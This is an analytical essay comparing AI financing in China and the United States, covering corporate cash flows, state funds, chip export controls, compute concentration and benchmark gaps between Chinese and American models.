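People who think state priority frees Chinese companies from pressure for profit often assume that American companies have stricter investors. The cash flows of the largest companies give little support to this:

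| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle |
| Free cash flow, 2025 | 170 billion yuan (about $24 billion) | $191 billion |
| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | −16 billion yuan (about −$2 billion) | $14 billion |
| Main outside money | Bank loans and share sales | Long-term bonds |

According to Rhodium, the five American companies borrowed $163 billion, net of repayments, in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. The six-month total is more than China is expected to spend on AI infrastructure in a year. Alphabet also sold $49.5 billion of shares and similar securities in June, nearly five times what Alibaba raised.

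American start-ups have had even more freedom to lose money. Yap cites figures of $267 billion for venture investment in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 and $20 billion in China. About $172 billion went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to PitchBook data in Bamboo Works. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public this year and was under no financial pressure to do so.

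American investors may have better companies to invest in, so these amounts don't show that they are careless. Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together report. Model revenue equals less than 8% of a year's capital expenditure in China and about 13% in the United States, where the figure counts only OpenAI and Anthropic. In both countries, developers earn far less than the infrastructure costs, although cloud companies also earn money from it in other ways.

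A better measure of investors' leniency is the ratio of a company's valuation to its revenue. Zhipu's ratio was well above Anthropic's, and Rhodium's comparison put Moonshot's valuation at about 50 times its annual revenue, against 34 times for OpenAI. By this measure, investors in Chinese developers were more lenient before the market fell, though they may also have expected faster growth from smaller companies. Most of the money behind those valuations was private.

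Because bonds have a public price, American lenders do apply one kind of pressure that has little equivalent in China. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk, and the yield on its bonds reached 7–8%. Investors offered to buy almost five dollars' worth of bonds for every dollar the big technology companies issued in February, but less than two in July. Amazon had to pay about 0.2 percentage points extra on the longest-dated part of a $25 billion issue.

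Chinese banks negotiate in private, so outsiders get no such warning when a lender becomes nervous about Tencent. But higher interest rates restrain most of these companies only mildly and haven't stopped the borrowing. Forecasters raised their estimates of American hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure from $529.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $870.5 billion by early November, as Yi Huan (易峘, 2026) reports in *AI融资热潮的兴起、裂痕与前景*.

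### What did companies do after their shares fell?

By mid-November, Tencent's share price had fallen about 40% since the start of the year. Its capital expenditure still reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 54% from the previous quarter and more than six times the year-earlier level. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion yuan.

Tencent's managers were evidently willing to disappoint shareholders, but chip supply explains part of the increase in its spending. Rhodium attributes Tencent's low spending in 2025 to trouble getting AI chips, and that low base makes the year-on-year increase look larger. Shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips were due to resume in August 2026. Tencent would have had good reason to buy them regardless of its share price, and it probably placed many of its orders before the worst of the fall.

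Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, 60% more than a year earlier but a quarter less than in the previous three months. Rao Fuying (饶富英, 2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba may lower its long-term targets for computing power and its overall investment plan. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the reason was that governments around the world are changing their policies on computing power, and did not mention the stock market. He still expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half.

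Alibaba can probably survive a bad year in the market comfortably without selling more shares, but a long slump would force it to borrow heavily or cut back. Its liquid assets at the end of June and the proceeds of the August share sale come to about 543 billion yuan, before subtracting its debts. That would last about three years at the June quarter's rate of outflow. If the outflow doubled at the peak, it would last only eighteen months, until the end of 2027.

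Tencent has less cash in hand. Its cash minus its debts fell from 146.9 billion yuan to 58.2 billion in the second quarter. At the end of June it also owned stakes worth about 875 billion yuan in other companies, including 487 billion in listed companies. A market fall would shrink this large reserve just when Tencent might need to sell. A 20% drop in the listed stakes would reduce their value by 97 billion yuan, more than Tencent's total cash outflow in the third quarter.

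The third-quarter figures therefore show that large companies can ignore falling share prices for several months, but they are weak evidence that companies could do so for several years. The rating agency Moody's judges that Chinese hyperscalers have less financial flexibility than American ones because their revenue and profits are smaller, according to Caixin's *穆迪：中国云厂商AI资本支出暴增 仍低于美国同行* (2026).

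### Which money would dry up?

If share prices stayed low for two or three years, the sources of money for Chinese AI would probably respond in different ways:

| Source | Likely response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listings and new share sales | Shrink at once | Investors pay less or refuse to buy |
| Private venture funds | Shrink more slowly | They can't sell their stakes through listings |
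| Large internet companies' earnings | Hold up, but cover less than the companies plan to spend | Advertising and shopping continue |
| State bank loans | Hold up for companies with collateral | The government wants banks to lend to technology |
| State telecoms operators | Probably hold up | They have steady customers and a state owner |
| National chip and AI funds | Hold up | Most of their money is already committed |
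| City funds and computing centres | Vary by city | Many local governments are short of money |

Model developers depend most on the funding in the first two rows of the table. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, from venture investors, listings and later share sales. A return to the 2025 level would cut their funding by 95%. Because they rent computing power from the large internet companies, those companies would also lose some of the cloud revenue that is supposed to justify their data centres.

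That collapse hadn't happened by October, when DeepSeek raised about 105 billion yuan while the STAR 50 was near its low. Less famous companies had a harder time. Shares in the robot maker Unitree, which listed in August, had halved by late October. Hong Hao, an investment manager in Hong Kong, told Reuters that the fall would stop many companies from listing.

If companies could not list their shares, redemption clauses would also let investors demand repayment from sound companies as well as weak ones. State investors tend to do so promptly, so they could deepen a slump that Beijing wants to soften.

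The internet companies' earnings are only partly protected. According to Huxiu's summary of Rhodium's report, 57% of the large cloud companies' revenue in 2025 was connected to consumer spending in China. Alibaba's shopping business has been in a price war with JD.com and Meituan, and its adjusted profit fell 44% in the last financial year. If households that lost money on shares bought less, advertising and sales would fall, although China's property slump probably affects household spending more.

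State banks could lend more, but mainly to companies with collateral or steady income, which few model developers have. Yap also notes that the banks' bad loans to other borrowers are rising, which could leave them with less to lend.

The telecoms operators are a more dependable source of AI spending. They don't need to sell shares to keep investing, and their customers pay for phone service in good years and bad. Guo Jin found that their computing businesses also make money overall. The state could ask them to buy more domestic chips if private demand fell, though there is no direct evidence yet that it would.

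Local governments are in a worse position. Wright (2026) argues in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that China's fiscal and financial systems have become increasingly inefficient at supporting growth. The local computing centres that already struggle to find customers therefore have the owners who can least afford to support them.

Many computing centres also depend on finance leasing, in which a leasing company buys equipment and rents it to the user over several years. According to official research figures in Huxiu, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved finance leasing. One company in Sichuan sold its equipment to leasing companies and rented it back, then used the cash to buy more chips. When it went bankrupt, 15 leasing companies lost money. Leasing companies that expect more such failures will demand higher rents or stop lending against chips,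 regardless of the government's plan for AI.

If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance cut the 540 billion yuan of spending counted earlier by, say, 30%, the gap would be 162 billion yuan, or 2.7 times the size of the national AI fund. The reported data-centre plan, at 400 billion yuan a year, could cover that more than twice over. But if the state built data centres in western provinces while Tencent cancelled orders for its own, China's total investment might hold steady while the computing power available to its best AI teams fell.

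### Chips before model developers

If the state invests more, Rhodium expects the money to go mainly to chips and much less to the developers of leading models. The state's record since 2023 supports this. Government guidance funds and investment platforms supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, mostly state-owned, supplied another 14%. Direct government investment made up about 30% of investment in AI cloud computing, and private investors supplied most of the money for models and applications.

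People who run state funds have reason to prefer chip factories to model developers. A chip factory has equipment that a lender can seize, and it looks good in an official's review, while a model developer's main assets are researchers who can leave. Chips are also the more urgent problem because sanctions limit access to advanced ones, whereas Chinese developers can still learn about models from published research.

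State support would therefore protect some companies from a market fall more than others. A chip maker such as SMIC could expect state money to continue through a slump. A company training large models could expect a rescue only if officials considered it as important as a factory, and 01.AI's history suggests that they don't see most developers that way. DeepSeek might be an exception because of its fame, but it has already raised enough money that it won't need a rescue soon.

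Supporting chip makers would still help developers indirectly, by giving them more and cheaper chips. But this takes time, and it works only if someone can afford to buy the chips. If a slump hit developers and cloud companies while state funds kept financing factories, China would have more capacity to make AI chips but fewer private customers for them. The state would then have to buy the chips itself, probably through the telecoms operators, or subsidise companies to buy them.

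### Would an American crash help China?

Commentators who expect China to benefit from a crash usually imagine one that begins in the United States. Cytera (2026) argues in *The AI Financial Fault Line* that in a long downturn China could keep up the investment its leaders care about while American companies cut back. The state could refinance weak projects, keep strategic companies alive and buy from domestic suppliers. Chatham House made a similar case in 2025. Cytera accepts that China would waste more capital and doesn't think an American crash would automatically make China the winner.

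China's potential gain is limited because American companies spend so much more. If American hyperscalers halved their $870.5 billion of capital expenditure, they would still spend about three times China's projected $139 billion. On current forecasts for 2027, they would have to cut spending by 86% to fall to China's level. A shorter or shallower crash could narrow the gap but would leave the United States well ahead in new computing power.

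American companies may also find it hard to cut spending quickly. When they last reported, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had signed leases worth about $1.09 trillion that had not yet begun. These were mostly for data centres, and some last 20 years or more. A company could leave a rented building half empty and save on chips, which are a large part of the total cost. But it would still owe the rent, so it has an incentive to use the building. Cytera's prediction that the United States would cut back faster fits start-ups and heavily indebted companies like Oracle better than it fits Microsoft.

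If American companies stopped building data centres, China would be hurt too, because some of its most successful AI suppliers would lose most of their customers. Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres, had sales of 39.6 billion yuan abroad in the first half of 2026 and only 2.2 billion in mainland China, according to Bamboo Works. Its foreign sales had roughly tripled in a year, while its mainland sales grew by less than 8%.

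An American crash could help Chinese buyers by making components cheaper. ByteDance raised its 2026 budget from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, so part of the increase bought no extra computing power. A fall in American demand would lower component prices for everyone. It would help less with the best AI chips, because American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying them.

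In *AI的金融时刻* (中金, 2026), CICC expects that if American AI investment disappoints, share prices will fall, capital expenditure will slow and some lenders will lose money before there is any risk of a wider financial crisis. It also estimates that the build-out will need about $3.5 trillion from outside investors and lenders over five years, which makes it vulnerable if they lose confidence. So far, though, Chinese investors' confidence has fallen further.

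### Is the greater danger too little investment?

The July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global treats a shortage of investment as China's main problem. It accepts that state-led investment will produce some redundant projects, but considers them worth tolerating to avoid technological stagnation. By the commentary's figures, AI capital expenditure accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, but contributed only a fraction of a percentage point to growth in China.

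Chinese spending has since risen sharply, as the commentary expected. Rhodium forecasts that it will double in 2026, which makes it hard to call the whole year a slump. But the warning has become more relevant again since the market fell, because model developers and some cloud companies were relying on share sales to pay for the next stage. Logan Wright, a co-author of Rhodium's report, told the New York Times that financing limits would "be probably more decisive" than chip shortages in the long run (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*).

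State money can address only some of the causes that the commentary gives for weak investment. It can make up for a cautious stock market, but it can't buy chips that the United States won't sell and Chinese factories can't yet make. It also does little about cheap labour, which gives Chinese employers less reason to pay for AI, or about the property slump and weak demand that have lowered companies' expected profits. A cloud company that borrows from a state bank to build another data centre still has to find chips to put in it and customers who will pay enough to cover the loan.

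## Does weaker profit discipline speed up or slow down AI capability in China?

While chips are scarce, weaker profit discipline probably does little to speed up progress in China's best AI models, because developers with patient investors still compete for the same chips as everyone else. The amount of funding currently matters less to capability than which projects get it and how long investors will wait. Patience may matter more because it lets a developer use its chips for research instead of serving customers. But the Chinese developer most insulated from investor pressure doesn't clearly have the best models.

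### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

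Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or one point about every 26 days. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. At that rate, the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months. But Qwen3-Max's true score could be anywhere from 139.8 to 153.2, which would put it between three weeks and a year behind.

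Converting a score gap into months also assumes that the frontier rises steadily. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points between January and May 2026. That would be almost seven months at the usual rate, but Epoch put the lag at only four. Both can be true if the leading models improved unusually fast that winter. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. The blogger scaling01 adds in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models rarely have exactly the same score. An analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the American one just above or below it, or fit a smooth line through both countries' scores, and each method gives a different number of months.

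The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI sees the gap between US and Chinese models widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.

CAISI's next published test of a leading Chinese model covered only hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, partly on a benchmark in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,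 study shows* (2026). A Chinese model can therefore be much further behind in one skill than its general score suggests.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how quickly a ranking can change. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis when it came out in October. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models probably explain much of the change. On a different index, Kimi reached an American model's level within 93 days. Artificial Analysis's points are on a different scale from Epoch's, so the 14-points-a-year rule doesn't apply to them.

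On general ability, then, most estimates put the best Chinese models somewhere between three and eight months behind.

### Is money or chips the tighter limit?

China's best AI models perform nearly as well as America's despite much lower spending, which suggests that capability does not depend mainly on money. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, although private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The 23-to-one investment ratio exaggerates the difference in resources because it leaves out state money and much of what large companies spend on their own data centres. Even so, Rhodium Group puts China's AI build-out at only 15–20% of the American level.

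China's shortage of chips is easiest to see at its largest sites. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and runs a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, which has to be large enough to remove the chips' heat. They think it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites they studied are likely to match it, yet it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

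Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about three quarters of the computing power of an H100, so together they equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of the capacity of one data center, Colossus 2. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips, but that supply has become unreliable. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The Hopper family includes the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the quarter's sales would have been 96,000 chips, enough for a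 little more than another Horinger. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

Chips rented abroad have been a larger source of computing power. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, more than the combined capacity of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. It was due to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

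Three weeks after that forecast, the United States moved to close the route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre using advanced American chips now needs a licence to provide "significant" computing to a company with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

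The rule constrains even companies with money, such as Moonshot. The vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia computing came from data centres outside China and was vital for training Kimi K3, according to *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that relays reporting by The Information. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The price was hardly the obstacle, since investors valued the company at $30 billion in June.

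### Why more money buys few extra chips

When the supply of chips is fixed, extra money mostly raises their price. Suppose sellers have 100,000 chips and buyers have 20 billion yuan to spend on them, or 200,000 yuan a chip. If state funds give the buyers another 10 billion, the price can rise to 300,000 yuan, but the country still has 100,000 chips. A developer with state money gets more chips, leaving fewer for its rivals. Patient investors can therefore help a company without helping China's AI as a whole.

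During DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026, rising prices meant that the same budget bought about a fifth fewer Nvidia servers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion. DeepSeek's October round would have paid for almost two and a half copies of it, but those copies would have needed more than a quarter of all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March.

Money can still pay for researchers, data and electricity. Electricity is already plentiful, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's huge expansion of power supply could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power lowers the cost of running Huawei's chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's, but it doesn't help Huawei make more of them. If chips became plentiful, finance could become the tighter limit. Rhodium saw signs of that in September, when domestic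 chip supply was growing and access to Nvidia's H200 seemed to be easing. It also warned that new tensions could cut off both chips and remote access later in the year, and they did.

State money could loosen the limit by expanding Chinese chipmaking, but only after years. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026. The ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, Huawei's main problem will be the performance of each chip, because it can't get the most advanced manufacturing and Nvidia's chips will have improved. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits, but its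 first AI chip with this design isn't due until 2030.

State support for domestic chips can also worsen the chip shortage in the short term. Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites. This gives Huawei customers and a reason to expand, but developers that could have trained on H200s have to wait or use worse chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce until 2028 or 2029. The United States may never have allowed that many, but the estimate suggests how much Chinese developers lose when Beijing blocks foreign chips.

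### What it costs to spread chips around

Where the money goes matters because a single large training run needs many chips in one place. Thousands of chips work on the same model at once and exchange results after every step. If each step takes ten seconds of calculation and one second of exchange, the chips sit idle 9% of the time. If the chips are spread across different cities and the exchange takes ten seconds, they sit idle half the time.

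Here is an illustration of what happens when developers divide up a large site. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. Horinger's rated speed is 1.6 × 10²⁰ calculations a second. Assume that it achieves a quarter of this in practice, and that Colossus 2 is 14 times as fast:

| Computing power available | Time for a training run the size of Grok 4's |
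|---|---|
| All of Colossus 2 | 10 days |
| All of Horinger | 145 days |
| Half of Horinger | 290 days |
| A tenth of Horinger | 4 years |

If ten developers shared Horinger equally, they would all finish after four years, and their models would be long out of date. If they took turns using the whole site, the first would finish after 145 days and the last would finish no later than under equal sharing. Rival companies don't take turns, but strict investors bring a market closer to that result by forcing weak developers to close, after which their chips go to the survivors. Local governments that each want their own computing centre or AI company have the opposite effect, because they spread chips across more developers.

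China's largest internet companies run their own clusters, so its AI chips are less scattered than they could be. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, far more than a city's thousand-chip centre could provide, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites experts who think a leading run could need millions by 2030. Dividing up the chip supply will therefore be a bigger handicap as training runs grow.

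Having many developers helps in one way, because they try different ideas. If each of ten teams has a 20% chance of finding a better way to train models, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If the successful team publishes its method, the others can use it within weeks. Small experiments can find many such methods, so a good arrangement would spread some chips among many teams for research and concentrate most of them for the final training run. Neither China's local funds nor private investors have a means of coordinating this.

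### Does patience leave more room for research?

Patience about profit affects research most directly when a company can't buy more chips, because it then has to divide the ones it has between training models and serving paying customers. If DeepSeek cut training from over 70% of its computing power to 30% to earn more, its researchers would have less than half as much computing power to work with. But its founder, rather than the state, gives it the freedom to avoid that choice.

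Pressure to sell also discourages work that delays or weakens the next model, such as switching to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for these chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. A company that spends a year adapting its training software may fall behind a rival that used the year to improve its product, but it is better off once American chips become unavailable. Funding that doesn't require quick returns could help such a company, and the state has its own reason to provide it, because other companies can learn from the work.

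It is harder to show that investors' patience has produced better models so far. DeepSeek has more freedom from its investors than any other Chinese start-up, while Moonshot depends on finding new investors. Yet in October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi on the Artificial Analysis index. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, because developers usually give the name "Flash" to a smaller, cheaper model. But Moonshot released two leading models within about three months, so the need to raise money evidently didn't stop it from doing ambitious work.

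Moonshot's investors wanted impressive models, and that kind of pressure can speed up research. Pressure to make a profit could slow it, since the quickest way to cut losses is to train less. Pressure for revenue falls between the two. It led Zhipu to sell software for programmers, who bring difficult problems and can tell whether the code works, so serving them may improve its models as well as bring in revenue. Zhipu's lower cost per token also lets it do more with scarce chips.

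### Other reasons the gap is narrow

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with far less computing, and the main explanations don't depend on patient investors. One is efficient training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about a sixteenth of its rough estimate for GPT-5. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference of a little over four months at the usual rate of progress. Kimi also scored about 19 points higher than the original GPT-4 while using only a fifth as much computing. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to train efficiently, whatever their investors want.

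Open publication also helps. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so a method that works at one company soon reaches the others. American companies benefit too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models. Such sharing helps a follower more than a leader, because the leader has less to learn from others.

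The most disputed explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of computing that another company paid for, which may explain part of the apparent efficiency of Chinese models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

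The best clue to the size of distillation's effect comes from DeepSeek's own researchers. Parekh writes that in October they put the gap at three to six months and estimated that it could widen to nine if American companies blocked distillation completely. By that estimate, distillation narrows the gap by three to six months, about as much as the entire present gap. The estimate is informal, and the researchers would rather keep their access, but they are well placed to make it.

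OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. The next generation of Chinese models will be an imperfect test of the effect, because the rule on renting chips abroad took effect two months later. If the gap between Chinese and American models widens in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which restriction was responsible, and even harder to attribute the change to China's investors.

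### Better models or wider use?

A country with slightly older models can use AI more widely than a country with the best one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that total computing power matters for the economy even when the best models score alike, because every company that uses AI needs chips to run it. RAND also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they fell slightly short on Epoch's index. Its argument about computing power has held up better, since the use of Chinese models has grown enormously.

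State priority may do more to spread the use of AI than to advance the frontier. The government can buy AI itself, tell state-owned companies to adopt it, and set targets such as the 70% penetration in the AI Plus plan. None of this requires a research breakthrough, and wide adoption suits China's cheaper models. A Mozilla report found Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier but drastically cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That gap may not matter to a factory inspecting its products or a hospital summarising its records.

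Scattered chips are also less of a handicap for serving users than for training models. Answering a question takes far fewer chips than training a model, so a small local centre that could never train a leading model can still serve users. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models for users and, more recently, to take part in training. Since many local centres already sit idle, better software for those chips might do more to widen AI use than building more centres.

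Adoption can also be wasteful. An official who has to report 70% penetration may count a chatbot that nobody opens. Loss-making AI companies can attract users with low prices, but those users may leave when prices rise. One benefit of ordinary profit discipline is that businesses pay the full cost of the AI tools they use, which is better evidence that the tools are useful.

Serving more users also leaves fewer chips for training frontier models. Suppose a developer uses 70% of its computing power for training and 30% for serving customers, and a government campaign doubles demand. If it can't get more chips and serves everyone, the share left for training falls to 40%. It could raise its prices, as DeepSeek did in August, or turn customers away, but then AI would spread more slowly than the government wants.
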